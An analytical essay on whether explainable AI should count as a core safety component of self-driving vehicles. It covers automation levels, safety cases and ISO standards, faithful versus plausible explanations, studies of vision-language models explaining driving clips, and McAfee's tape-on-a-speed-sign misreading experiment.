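# Explainable AI in self-driving vehicles: its proposed uses and the case for it as a core safety component

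## How self-driving systems work and how they are argued to be safe

A self-driving vehicle uses sensors and software to do some or all of the work of a human driver. Much of that software now consists of neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer sets by training on examples. These networks are good at tasks like finding people in camera images, but nobody can look through the parameters and see why a particular image led to a particular output. Explainable AI (XAI) is a family of methods for explaining why an AI system produced a given output or how the system works as a whole.

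Researchers first applied XAI to driving mainly to win public trust. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) go further in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, calling it an essential tool for meeting the requirements of safe driving AI. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) argue in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that explanations can contribute to a vehicle's safety analysis. Judging these proposals requires some knowledge of how the vehicles work and how engineers argue that they are safe.

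### One scene, two designs

A car is travelling at 40 km/h down a city street at dusk when a pedestrian in a dark coat steps out from between two parked vans 25 metres ahead. The car covers about 11 metres a second and needs roughly 9 metres to stop when braking hard on a dry road, so the system has a little under a second and a half to detect the pedestrian and start braking.

A modular system splits driving into separate parts. Perception turns camera images, along with laser and radar measurements if the car has those sensors, into a list of objects. One entry might describe a pedestrian 25 metres ahead, moving left at walking pace, with 80 per cent confidence. Prediction estimates how each object is likely to move over the next few seconds, such as a 70 per cent chance that the pedestrian keeps walking and a 30 per cent chance that they stop. Planning compares possible paths for the car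 and picks one, in this case a full stop in lane. Control converts the chosen path into brake pressure and steering angle.

In a modular system, an engineer can read what each module passes to the next. If the car braked late for a pedestrian, the engineer can tell from the log whether the perception module listed the pedestrian late, or listed them in time but the prediction module treated them as standing still. Atakishiyev and colleagues write that this makes the origin of an error easy to identify. But often the error can be traced only as far as a module, because the perception module is usually a neural network itself. The log may record that it labelled the pedestrian a litter bin for six tenths of a second, but not why it did.

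Because each stage relies on the output of the one before it, an early mistake carries through the later stages and grows. If perception wrongly identifies an object as a bin, prediction assigns it no movement, planning does not slow the car down, and control accurately carries out the wrong plan.

An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one trained network that turns sensor data into a path or control commands. In the dusk scene, the network takes in images, passes thousands of numbers from layer to layer, and outputs a braking command. A person can inspect the images and the command, but the numbers in between are unlabelled, and none of them is guaranteed to stand for "pedestrian".

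Such a network also learns to brake for pedestrians through training, not from a rule that someone wrote. In imitation learning, engineers record expert drivers and adjust the network until its output matches what the experts did. In reinforcement learning, the network controls a car, usually in simulation, and receives a numerical reward for each action. Training adjusts it to favour actions with the highest expected total of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The only written record of what the engineers wanted is the driving data or the reward formula.

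Atakishiyev and colleagues point out that training an end-to-end system adjusts every internal stage towards the final task of driving well, whereas a separate perception module is built only to produce good object lists. One shared network also needs less computing. On this basis, they describe a trade-off in which the modular design is easier to explain but may perform less safely, and the end-to-end design is the reverse. Kuznietsov and colleagues note in passing that the trade-off between performance and transparency is arguably not real. The case for it here rests on how the two designs are trained, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of how they drive.

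Some systems use an intermediate design called modular end-to-end planning, in which engineers keep several modules but train them jointly to improve the final plan. Such a system may still produce a readable list of objects, but this does not show that the plan depended on the list. Driving vision-language-action models, a newer kind of end-to-end system, also write text about the scene, and the plan may not depend on that text either.

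### Who is driving, and where

Safety depends more on the software in that second and a half when no person is supposed to be watching the road. The usual terms for this come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the system can drive everywhere a competent human could). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most here.

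At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, while the human driver watches for objects and events and responds to whatever the system misses. If the car does not slow for a pedestrian, the driver must brake. Drivers keep this responsibility even when they are not paying attention. In SAE's example, a person who neglects the road with adaptive cruise control engaged is still the driver.

At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task, within limits, and the person behind the wheel may look away. That person must be ready to take over when the system issues a request to intervene, which it does when it has failed or is about to leave the conditions it can handle. The system has to respond to the pedestrian itself, because a takeover usually takes a few seconds, according to Atakishiyev and colleagues, and the scene allows less time than that.

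At Level 4 the system performs the whole driving task and also deals with its own failures, by bringing the car to a safe stop if necessary. Anyone on board is a passenger, even in the driver's seat. A person elsewhere may still advise the system, which continues to do the driving. In an example from SAE, a Level 4 vehicle stops for a large object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, recognises the object as an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed.

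A level applies to the feature in use, so one car can offer Level 2 on a country road and Level 3 in a motorway traffic jam. The level reflects the maker's design and instructions, so an observer cannot work it out by watching the car drive. SAE International assigns only technical roles; liability after a crash is a matter for the law.

Systems at Levels 1 to 4 are limited to an operational design domain, the conditions in which the maker designed them to work. These can include types of road, areas, speeds, weather and times of day. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A daylight-only limit is one way to deal with the pedestrian at dusk, because the vehicle should not be on the road then. The boundary is not always sharp. In another SAE example, a Level 3 motorway feature needs visible lane lines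 but can use its map and the car in front to get through a short stretch of faded paint. It prompts the human to take over only if the lines stay faint for longer. Companies also set limits for commercial reasons, so a limit does not always show how much the technology can do.

By late 2026 Level 4 vehicles were carrying large numbers of paying passengers. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, was running its driverless service in 14 cities in September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). On 14 October it opened the service to anyone with the app in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, according to *From the road* (Waymo, 2026), a series of short company posts. In California alone the company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty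 Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). When Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone on 4 August, it had not yet begun driverless testing on the city's freeways, so the operational design domain for public rides excluded them.

### The safety case

With no human driver to fall back on, a company needs some way to show that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the street. The common form is a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, trace its spread among makers of autonomous vehicles to UL 4600, a safety standard published in 2020. They describe three ingredients. A claim states something about the system, evidence supports it, and an argument explains why the evidence is good enough. For the dusk scene a very small piece of a safety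 case might go like this:

- Claim: on the streets and at the speeds of its operational design domain, the vehicle stops in time for a pedestrian who steps out at dusk 25 metres ahead.
- Argument: stopping in time takes early detection, a correct forecast and prompt braking, and the tests of each cover the clothing, light and road surfaces found on those streets.
- Evidence: detection rates on recorded dusk scenes, forecasts checked against what real pedestrians did next, and stopping distances measured on a test track.

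In a real safety case, engineers divide the top claim, roughly that the automated driver is safe enough for its operational design domain, into layers of smaller claims until evidence directly supports each claim at the lowest level. The reasoning is inductive, so the evidence supports the conclusion without proving it. A sceptic can challenge any step, and might object, for example, that the recorded scenes contain few people in dark coats.

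The small example also assumes a modular design. It divides "stops in time" into detection, forecast and braking because a modular system has separate parts for these tasks. With an end-to-end system, engineers can test whether the whole car stops, but they can't check a separate claim about detection unless they find a way to determine from the network what it has detected.

Streets and software change, so a safety case that was sound can become false within months. Wagner and Carlan therefore tie claims to indicators that the company keeps measuring. Some count harm or near-harm directly, such as crashes, traffic violations and near misses. These are the most informative, but data on them is scarce before launch, when the fleet has driven little. Others, such as how often perception fails, are available sooner and help predict harm. If an indicator contradicts a claim, the company has to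 find out why, and may have to take the fleet off the road in the meantime.

### Three ISO documents and the trouble with trained networks

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) shape what goes into a safety case for a car, and each covers different hazards.

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software, such as a failed chip or a programming error. Its software volume, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), does not cover nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing has malfunctioned.

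ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses that omission. It covers hazards from a system that works as designed but not well enough, such as a camera and detector that have no faults but miss a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk. ISO notes in the standard that such shortcomings are a particular concern with machine learning.

The newest of these documents is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, a "publicly available specification" that ISO published in December 2024. It adapts and extends both older documents for AI inside road vehicles. ISO judged that AI varies too much and changes too fast for detailed requirements, so the guidance focuses on how to build a safety argument for the AI parts of a particular vehicle. Before it was published, Kuznietsov and colleagues had written that no standard explicitly addressed data-driven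 AI in automated driving. That part of their case for XAI is now out of date, but the difficulty behind it remains.

The difficulty starts with how ISO 26262 handles software. Engineers write the safety requirements, design an architecture, break it into small units of code, check each unit, then combine the units and test the result. They can trace every requirement to specific code and every piece of safety-related code back to a requirement. For example, a programmer can write the rule "if an object in the car's path is closer than the stopping distance, brake fully" in about ten lines, and deleting those lines removes the behaviour. A reviewer can compare the lines with the rule, and a tester can try distances on either side of the threshold.

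Engineers train a network to detect pedestrians at dusk because nobody can write that requirement out in terms of pixels. The finished network's code is a short program that multiplies and adds, and it runs the same way for a pedestrian, a bus or an empty road. The network's ability to tell these apart depends on its parameters, a great many of which contribute to each output and none of which is labelled. A reviewer could therefore approve every line of code without learning anything about how the network detects pedestrians at dusk. When the network misses a pedestrian, the program has still run exactly as written, so there may be no fault of the kind ISO 26262 addresses. ISO/PAS 8800 includes one annex on the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning and another on how to identify "software units" within a neural network, a question that hardly arises for ordinary code.

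Atakishiyev and colleagues repeat a list of four problems from earlier work by Salay and colleagues. Two training runs on the same data can produce networks that behave differently, training data cover only part of what happens on roads, the error rate in testing may not reliably predict the error rate in use, and the networks are opaque. Explanations are directly relevant to opacity. They might also help to expose gaps in the training data, if they show that a network has learned to rely on something peculiar to its training scenes, but they cannot make training repeatable.

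McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* that existing safety processes still hold but need supplementing where machine learning handles perception and decisions. That seems right as far as it goes. A requirement that can't be traced to a line of code can be traced to data and tests instead, and ISO/PAS 8800 has whole chapters on each. For example, engineers can require a certain number of dusk scenes in the training set and a certain detection rate on dusk scenes held back from training, and an auditor can check both.

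A reviewer can read the rules in ordinary code and judge what the program will do in situations nobody tested. A trained network has no such readable rules, so the reviewer must guess how far its test results apply to a new street or a pedestrian in a different coat. Supporters of XAI want explanations to give reviewers some of the information they would get from reading ordinary code.

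## What counts as an explanation of a driving decision

A line of text on a dashboard, a picture with the influential pixels shaded and a planner made of readable rules are all called explanations, but a reviewer learns very different things from each. Kuznietsov and colleagues define five properties that an explanation might depend on, and complain that people often use the five terms interchangeably. The example of the pedestrian at dusk is enough to show how the properties differ. Suppose the car brakes hard and stops in time.

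### Five notions and one braking decision

Interpretability is a property of the system itself. A system is interpretable if it is simple enough for a reasonably experienced person to understand its output and how it was produced from the input. A braking rule written in ten lines of ordinary code easily meets this standard, unlike a trained network.

Explainability requires much less. The system only has to provide an explanation along with its output, so a car that stops and displays "Braking for pedestrian" qualifies. Kuznietsov and colleagues add that the explanation ought to convey the reasoning behind the output, but may not accurately reflect what caused it. An engineer could therefore make a car explainable by adding a text generator to a network whose workings people can't understand.

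The stop was justifiable if it was a good decision. Braking was a good decision because a person was in the car's path, and anyone can establish this from the video without knowing how the software works. It would still be justifiable if the network had reacted instead to a headlight reflected in the side of a van. What counts as a good decision depends on the application and the designers' ethical framework. If the stop had spared the pedestrian but caused a collision behind the car, the designers would have to state what they count as good.

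Traceability means that an outside auditor can follow the whole chain of causes, here from camera image to brake pressure. A system that relies on a black box, a component whose workings nobody can follow, is not traceable. This rules out the modular car, because its perception network is a black box. Even a system built only from readable parts can be untraceable if it has too many for an auditor to get through.

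Kuznietsov and colleagues use "transparency" broadly, for the result of many measures that help people understand and use a system, including documentation, standards and risk assessments as well as XAI. In the stop example, transparency would include whether the company has told anyone that the car is meant to operate at dusk.

A car can make a justifiable stop and show an explanation for it on the dashboard even if its driving system is neither interpretable nor traceable. This is roughly true of a car that uses an end-to-end driving model and has a text display.

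In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021) say in a footnote that they use "explainable" and "interpretable" interchangeably. This can cause confusion because driving systems often have one property without the other. When Atakishiyev and colleagues describe the modular design as more explainable, they mean that engineers can inspect its modules. They also count as explanations the sentences that a language model writes after watching a driving video. Because one word covers both, readers can mistake an argument for inspectable modules as support for on-screen text. A message such as "Braking for pedestrian" describes one stop, but an engineer who can read the braking rule can work out what the car will do on a street it has never seen.

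### Faithful and plausible

The definition of explainability does not require an explanation to be true of the system. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful to the extent that it reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. They write about language-processing software, but Kuznietsov and colleagues draw the same distinction for driving. If a pedestrian is in front of the car, "Braking for pedestrian" is a very plausible explanation, but it is faithful only if the pedestrian is what made the network brake.

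The message alone cannot show whether the pedestrian affected the decision. One way to gather evidence is to erase the pedestrian from the image and run the network again. Atakishiyev and colleagues reproduce an example from earlier research in which this edit changed the driving command from stop to go, which is good reason to think the pedestrian mattered.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement can't measure faithfulness. People who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so researchers who ask people to rate explanations are measuring plausibility. An explanation that improves users' performance isn't necessarily faithful either. They imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users do better because the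 odd highlights warn them of a mistake, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. Similarly, captions that were tidy when a car was right and garbled when it was wrong would help a driver supervise it, even if none of them reflected how the car made its decisions.

They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who relies on one when considering a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. Similarly, an engineer at a car company might find "Braking for pedestrian" in thousands of logs and conclude that the network detects pedestrians, when it has actually learned to brake between parked vans. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, because people use explanations to persuade and to justify themselves as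 well as to teach. On this view, engineers who train a text generator to sound right are training it to persuade.

Perfect faithfulness is unrealistic because an explanation only approximates the model's reasoning and loses information. A determined critic will always find some input on which the two differ. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task or range of inputs, though they leave how to measure this as an open problem. Their approach suits driving, where the operational design domain already limits the inputs. It also means that a method that is faithful enough on dry streets at noon needs a separate check at dusk.

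How an explanation is produced gives some clue to its faithfulness. An after-the-fact (post-hoc) method runs once the system has decided, and usually has access only to the system, its input and its output. It works on almost any system. Many heat maps are post-hoc, as are most uses of Shapley values, which attribute influence on the output to parts of the input. A built-in (ante-hoc) method takes its explanation directly from the information the system used to decide, as when a planner prints the rule it has just applied. Kuznietsov and colleagues consider built-in methods less widely applicable but generally more trustworthy and easier to verify.

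However, Jacovi and Goldberg warn that researchers still have to test whether a system called "inherently interpretable" is in fact interpretable. They give the example of attention, the set of weights by which some networks favour certain parts of the input over others, which researchers had taken for a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on it. The boundary of built-in explanation is also loose in practice. Kuznietsov and colleagues reserve the term for systems that work at least partly with symbols such as rules, but then classify several text generators for ordinary end-to-end networks as built-in.

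### One decision or the whole model

Explanations also differ in how much they cover. Kuznietsov and colleagues call an explanation local if it concerns one input, cohort if it concerns a group of inputs, and global if it concerns the whole model. "The car braked because a pedestrian stepped out" is local. A finding that the network detects people at dusk mainly by the movement of their legs would be a cohort explanation. A decision tree that imitated the planner in every situation would be a global explanation.

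Atakishiyev and colleagues use "global" differently in their 2021 overview, where a global explanation covers all the high-level decisions of one trip, such as changing the route halfway. Even a full explanation of this kind may give no information about how the network will behave in the future.

Whole-model explanations of end-to-end driving are rare. In their later paper on safety, Atakishiyev and colleagues could name only one, a testing method called DeepTest, and it fits the category only loosely. It measures how much of the network a set of test images activates, which shows how thorough the tests are, not how the network decides. The claims in a safety case, however, cover every street in the operational design domain.

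### Tape on a speed limit sign

A fault in a real car shows how much a faithful explanation can leave out. McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) is the security company's own account of 18 months spent trying to make car cameras misread road signs. (ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems.) The researchers first designed stickers that caused errors in a webcam-based sign reader they had built. When they put four of the stickers on a 35 mph sign, two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X with cameras from the supplier Mobileye, displayed a limit of 85 mph.

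The researchers then removed stickers to see how few were needed. They ended up with a single strip of black electrical tape, about two inches long, that extended the middle bar of the 3. The cruise control in these cars could take its set speed from the sign. When the driver double-tapped the lever to engage it, the car began to accelerate towards 85, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed.

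The trick seemed to work only the first time the driver engaged cruise control, and only on cars with what Tesla called hardware pack 1, which used Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip. It did not appear to work on a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's newest camera, although McAfee describes that testing as very limited. Fortune (2020) reports that Tesla stopped using Mobileye's systems in 2016. McAfee called the work "highly academic". It is poor evidence about the cars of 2026, but it is a clear example of a fault with a known cause.

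Atakishiyev and colleagues propose that a car in this position should give the people on board the message "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating". This is faithful to how the cruise control worked, since the car sped up because the camera system passed on the number 85. A driver who knows the limit is 35 could notice the mistake and brake. A more plausible message, such as "Road clear, accelerating", would have hidden the fault. But the benefit over the real cars is modest, since they already displayed the 85 and the message would add only that the car was acting on it.

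The message does not explain why the camera read 85. Atakishiyev (2024) argues in *Development of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Autonomous Vehicles* that the same message in a log would help disclose that the vision system was not fully secure against attack. It would narrow the search, because an engineer who compared the log with a map would know that the sign reader was at fault and the cruise control was not. But glare, dirt or a badly painted sign could produce the same log entry, so the engineer would have no reason to suspect tape.

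Identifying the tape as the cause requires a counterfactual explanation, which gives a small change to the input that would have changed the output. McAfee's researchers were working towards one when they removed stickers, watched the display and learned that one strip was enough. Their result doesn't show how the network came to classify a digit with a longer bar as an 8. Atakishiyev and colleagues write that a causal explanation is the appropriate kind for this case, but the message they propose gives the cause of the acceleration without explaining why the car misread the sign.

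Mobileye instead told MIT Technology Review that a human could have misread the sign too, according to TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding*. In Kuznietsov and colleagues' terms, this is a justification, because it defends the reading as reasonable without explaining how the camera arrived at it.

### Six clips and a model that only watches

In the sign example, the report is true but does not identify the cause. Atakishiyev and colleagues tested explanations that had no connection to the driving system. They used Video-LLaVA, an early general-purpose model that answers written questions about videos, and asked it about six driving clips of 4 to 12 seconds.

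Three clips came from BDD-A, a collection of real driving videos. For one clip, the model's answer was that the car stopped while a pedestrian crossed, and for another, that it stopped because cyclists were crossing. When the question was why the car had moved to the right-hand lane, the answer was that it was following traffic rules and either avoiding obstacles or preparing to turn. Atakishiyev and colleagues count all three answers as correct, which is generous to the last one because it would fit almost any lane change.

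The other three clips came from SHIFT, a set of simulated scenes, and the model failed on each. One scene had no traffic light, but when asked which light was visible, the model reported a red one. In another, the car was turning right, but when asked why it was turning left, the model answered that the left turn avoided a collision with oncoming traffic. In the last, the car drove straight through a red light. When asked simply why the car had decided to move forward, the model answered that the light had turned green.

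Six hand-picked clips cannot establish a failure rate. The type of footage is also a confound, because every success was on real footage and every failure on simulated footage. An earlier test by Atakishiyev avoids this confound by using five still scenes from BDD-A. A related model, LLaVA, was given one fair question and one question with a false premise about each scene. It answered every false question as if the premise were true. At one junction, the car was going straight and a sign prohibited right turns, but LLaVA's explanation was that the car was turning right because the light was green. Atakishiyev attributes such answers to a known weakness of these models, in which the wording of the question influences the answer more than the image does.

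Twenty people then judged LLaVA's answers. Between 12 and 20 of them accepted each answer to a fair question, and nobody accepted an answer to a false one. They could see the car's true action, which must have made the false answers easier to catch. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, ratings like these measure plausibility, however careful the raters are.

Atakishiyev and colleagues sort pairs of actions and explanations into four combinations:

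| | Right explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right action | The car stops for cyclists, and the answer mentions the cyclists. | The car turns right, and the answer explains a left turn. |
| Wrong action | The car runs a red light, and the answer is that it should have stopped. | The car runs a red light, and the answer is that the light had turned green. |

None of the six clips produced a wrong action with a right explanation, so they wrote the hypothetical example in the table themselves. They expect a right explanation of a wrong action to help engineers find faults. A wrong explanation of a right action mainly damages trust, and they would prefer a system that gives no explanation to one that gives a convincing but false one. They consider a wrong action with a wrong explanation the worst combination, because the car does something unsafe and the explanation hides it.

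An explanation can be true of the scene, true of the system, both or neither, but in this scheme "right" means only that it fits the scene. The message about the 85 limit is false about the road and accompanies a wrong action, so it would be grouped with the invented green light. Yet it accurately reports what the system was acting on, and an engineer could use it. The hypothetical answer about the red light is correct about the car's action but doesn't explain why the car drove on. The car might have missed the light, taken it for green, or detected it correctly and planned badly, and each of these would need a different repair.

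Video-LLaVA could not report the system's reasons even if it described every scene perfectly. The model writes its answer one word at a time. In simplified form, the formula that Atakishiyev gives for the probability of an answer is

p(answer | video, question) = p(word 1 | video, question) × p(word 2 | video, question, word 1) × …

and so on to the last word. No term in it comes from the driving system. Suppose two cars stop at the same crossing, one because it has detected the cyclists and the other because its map shows a stop line there. If the two videos are identical, the model gives every possible answer the same probability for both cars. "The car stopped because cyclists were crossing" is then faithful for one car and unfaithful for the other, and the model has no way to tell which car it is watching. A real system may also rely on laser, radar or map data that never appear in the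 video. In the BDD-A clips people were driving, so there was no driving software whose reasons the model could have reported.

Newer video models may well detect the red light. Their descriptions of the scene will be more accurate, but they will have no more access to the driving system's reasons than Video-LLaVA did.

Kim and colleagues had already made this distinction for driving in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018). They call an explanation introspective if it draws on the workings of the controller, the network that drives the car, and a rationalization if it draws only on the controller's output. They built a text generator of each kind and trained the introspective one to focus on the same regions of the image as the controller, so that its sentences would describe parts of the scene that had mattered to the driving.

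This gives the generator only a little information from inside the system. Two controllers can focus on the same patch of road, one because of a cyclist and the other because of a painted line. The generator learned its wording from explanations that people had written for driving videos, and Jacovi and Goldberg point out that training on human explanations does not guarantee faithfulness. The generator learns to write what a person would say about the scene, and researchers need separate tests to find out whether that is also what caused the controller's decision.

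## The argument that explanation is a core part of vehicle safety

The case for XAI in driving covers more than text explanations, which would be a poor safety measure if they only sounded right. Kuznietsov and colleagues also include readable planners, components that check the car's decisions and tools that generate dangerous test scenes. They call XAI "an essential tool" but later describe it as "only a partial measure", because safe AI also requires rigorous testing, documentation, standards and estimates of the system's uncertainty. The strength of their wording varies elsewhere too. They write in the introduction that XAI "may become" essential to developers, and in the conclusion they call it a promising way to address several of the requirements.

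### Where "essential" comes from

Before reviewing any methods, Kuznietsov and colleagues conclude that XAI is essential. They found no published requirements specifically for AI in automated driving, so they started from two general lists of what makes AI trustworthy, one from the European Commission and one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Each list has seven entries, including privacy, fairness, safety and accountability. They argue that XAI helps meet these requirements because it makes decisions understandable to the people involved, lets investigators trace failures, and helps developers inspect and debug the system, which can make it more robust.

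The argument is partly circular. The European list includes transparency and the American one includes being "explainable and interpretable", so methods for explaining AI necessarily count as essential. Of the benefits its proponents name, debugging most directly affects whether the car hits a pedestrian. They do not give a comprehensive account of safety requirements, which they say would need a separate publication.

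The review that follows addresses a different question, namely which XAI methods researchers have proposed for safe or trustworthy driving. Between 22 and 26 September 2023, the team searched the research databases Scopus, Web of Science and IEEE Xplore for papers whose titles, abstracts and keywords combined words for explaining or interpreting with words for self-driving and for safety or trust. After removing duplicates, they had 256 papers on methods and 17 on overall frameworks. They kept the 84 that proposed something concrete, gave safety or trust as a motive, and dealt with perception, prediction, planning or control.

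Other researchers can repeat this search, but they could not repeat those in the earlier reviews that the team examined. However, a paper could enter the collection because its authors wanted safer driving, even if they had not shown any gain in safety. The team also excluded papers that did not attempt explanation, so the collection cannot show whether engineers could make vehicles equally safe without it. The search is also old enough that it found little on generative models, including those that describe the scene in text.

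### Five kinds of method

Kuznietsov and colleagues sorted the methods into five categories. One is interpretable design, in which people can directly understand the driving system or one of its modules. Some planners, for example, search a small tree of manoeuvres such as "change lane" or "stop", and an engineer can inspect the tree to see why the planner chose one. The team think such designs may let engineers verify formal claims about safety, although building them takes a lot of expert knowledge. They found no end-to-end system in this category.

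A surrogate model is a simple model trained to imitate a complex one. Ponn and colleagues, whose work the review describes, trained a set of decision trees to predict a camera-based detector's score from facts about the scene. They then used Shapley values to estimate how much each fact mattered. In the dusk scene, this method might show that darkness lowers the score more than distance does. Because a surrogate only approximates the original model, it cannot give a formal guarantee about that model.

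Interpretable monitoring puts a readable component alongside the learned system to check its output as the car drives. This component is often a decision tree that scores the risk of a proposed manoeuvre. In interpretable validation, engineers use a readable algorithm before release to generate dangerous behaviour by other road users. Corso and Kochenderfer, for instance, searched for likely failures and expressed them in a formal language for describing how things change over time. Only five papers fall into this category.

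Auxiliary explanations are by far the largest category, with about 35 papers. They are by-products of the driving software, such as heat maps, attention weights and generated text. Kuznietsov and colleagues write that validation greatly improves safety and that monitoring greatly improves "(perceived) safety", but that auxiliary explanations usually do not reveal enough to improve either safety or trustworthiness. These ratings are the reviewers' judgements, not measurements. Even so, they complicate the case that explanation is a core part of vehicle safety. End-to-end systems are the hardest for people to interpret, and 18 of the 20 methods listed for them in the review's summary tables are auxiliary explanations, the kind the reviewers rate lowest for safety.

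### Five uses for an explanation

In their paper on the safety of end-to-end driving, Atakishiyev and colleagues classify explanations by what people could do with them. In "explain to control", live explanations let a driver or passenger step in when the car is about to make a mistake. In "explain to enhance", engineers use explanations of past behaviour to find and correct errors. "Explain to defend" covers the search for security weaknesses, such as a camera that misreads a sign with tape on it. In "explain to adapt", developers learn how the system handles rare situations and keep refining it. "Explain to comply" lets authorities check the system's decisions against regulations.

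They present these as five ways to measure the value of explanations, but they describe possible benefits without measuring any. Neither paper links its list to the other's, so the pairing below is approximate.

| Use of the explanation | Who acts on it, and when | Closest kinds of method |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A driver or passenger, within seconds | Auxiliary explanations |
| Enhance | Engineers, after a fault or near miss | Auxiliary explanations, surrogate models |
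| Defend | Security engineers, before or after an attack | Monitoring, interpretable design |
| Adapt | Developers, over months of operation | Validation, surrogate models |
| Comply | A regulator or auditor, before approval or at a review | Interpretable design, validation |

Monitoring fits this list badly because a monitor can prevent a crash without anyone reading an explanation. If it rejects a path that would hit the pedestrian, the pedestrian is safe even if nobody on board learns why the car stopped. The engineers who check the monitor do need to understand how it works. Evidence that monitors prevent collisions would therefore support building simple components that engineers can check, but it would not show that passengers or regulators benefit from explanations. Kuznietsov and colleagues propose a framework, SafeX, in which a monitoring system both checks each module and answers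 users' questions.

### Explanations as a test of compliance

Atakishiyev and colleagues give explanations a formal place in the approval of a vehicle in their 2021 overview. They start with a controller. If E is the set of all situations the car can meet and A is the set of actions it can take, the controller is a function

C: E → A

that maps situations to actions. In the dusk scene it might map the camera images to full braking. They call a controller "end-to-end" if it has an action for every situation in E, which is a broader meaning than a single trained network. This definition guarantees that the car always does something, but the action may still be the wrong one.

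A compliance component represents the regulator's job of judging whether the controller's actions are safe. One way to judge this is simulation, which Atakishiyev and colleagues compare to a driving school. Simulation is expensive, and confidence in the result depends on how accurate the simulator is and how many situations it covers. Another way is verification, or proving that the controller chooses a safe action in every situation.

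The explanation component connects the controller to the regulator by giving a reason for each action. Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest that compliance could then be tested by asking the controller to explain its intended behaviour. The regulator would confirm compliance once enough of the explanations were correct and safe. Atakishiyev and colleagues do not say how many would be enough, and their only figure is an example about driving performance, in which an agency requires a system to comply with the regulations in at least 90 per cent of N safety tests.

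That standard would let through very dangerous cars. Say N is 1,000 and 20 of the tests are versions of the dusk scene. A car that hits the pedestrian in all 20 and passes the other 980 scores 98 per cent.

Rare errors are even harder to catch. Suppose a car has a single fault, which kills someone on one ride in a million. If p is the chance of a fatal error on one ride, the chance that the fault appears at least once in N randomly chosen test rides is

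1 − (1 − p)^N

If a fault kills an average of one person per million rides, 1,000 test rides have about a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing it, so the car would almost always get a perfect score. A hypothetical fleet with this fault and 1.5 million rides a month, roughly Waymo's driverless volume in California in September 2026, would kill about three people every two months. Engineers would need about three million test rides for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once.

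A good reply is that the 90 per cent is only an example, and a regulator could demand a perfect score on every test where a life is at stake. More importantly, a pass or a fail records only what the car did, whereas an explanation may give a reason that also applies to other scenes. If the network brakes for parked vans and ignores people, and every dusk test includes vans, the car will pass all 20 tests and would pass 2,000 more like them. But an engineer who erases the pedestrian from just one scene and sees the car brake anyway has strong evidence of the fault.

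The reply works only if the explanations are faithful. It also does little about errors that occur only in conditions the tests didn't include. If the car fails only when low sun reflects off a wet road, an explanation of why it stopped at dusk may not reveal the problem. Atakishiyev and colleagues recognise this difficulty and name coverage of alternative behaviours as a challenge for their approach, as it already is in ordinary software verification.

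### Four premises and three meanings of "core"

Neither group sets out its argument step by step. The case for explanation as a core part of safety seems to need four premises:

1. Learned driving systems are opaque, and existing safety assurance does not cover them.
2. Explanation methods reveal why these systems act as they do.
3. Someone can use this information in time to lower the risk.
4. No other evidence does the same job.

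How many of these have to be true depends on what "core" means. If it means useful, only the second and third have to be true, and only for one of the five uses. An explanation that helps engineers find one dangerous fault before release is useful, even if passengers learn nothing from the text on their screens.

If "core" means necessary, the claim is that nobody could show without explanations that a learned driving system is acceptably safe. This is the natural reading of "an essential tool", and it needs all four premises. It depends most on the fourth, because a method can be very useful and still be replaceable.

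A third reading is that enough good explanations would establish safety by themselves. Kuznietsov and colleagues reject this outright. The compliance rule in the 2021 overview comes close to it, although Atakishiyev and colleagues also want simulation and real driving to help confirm compliance. The calculation about rare errors counts heavily against this reading, because explanations of a limited set of tests don't cover situations the tests left out.

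### Whether existing assurance covers learned systems

The first half of premise 1 is largely right, because engineers can't read a trained network the way they read ordinary code. The second half is dated, because ISO/PAS 8800 came out after the review. That document covers safety requirements, safety analysis and monitoring on the road, as well as data and tests. ISO now lists it as due for revision.

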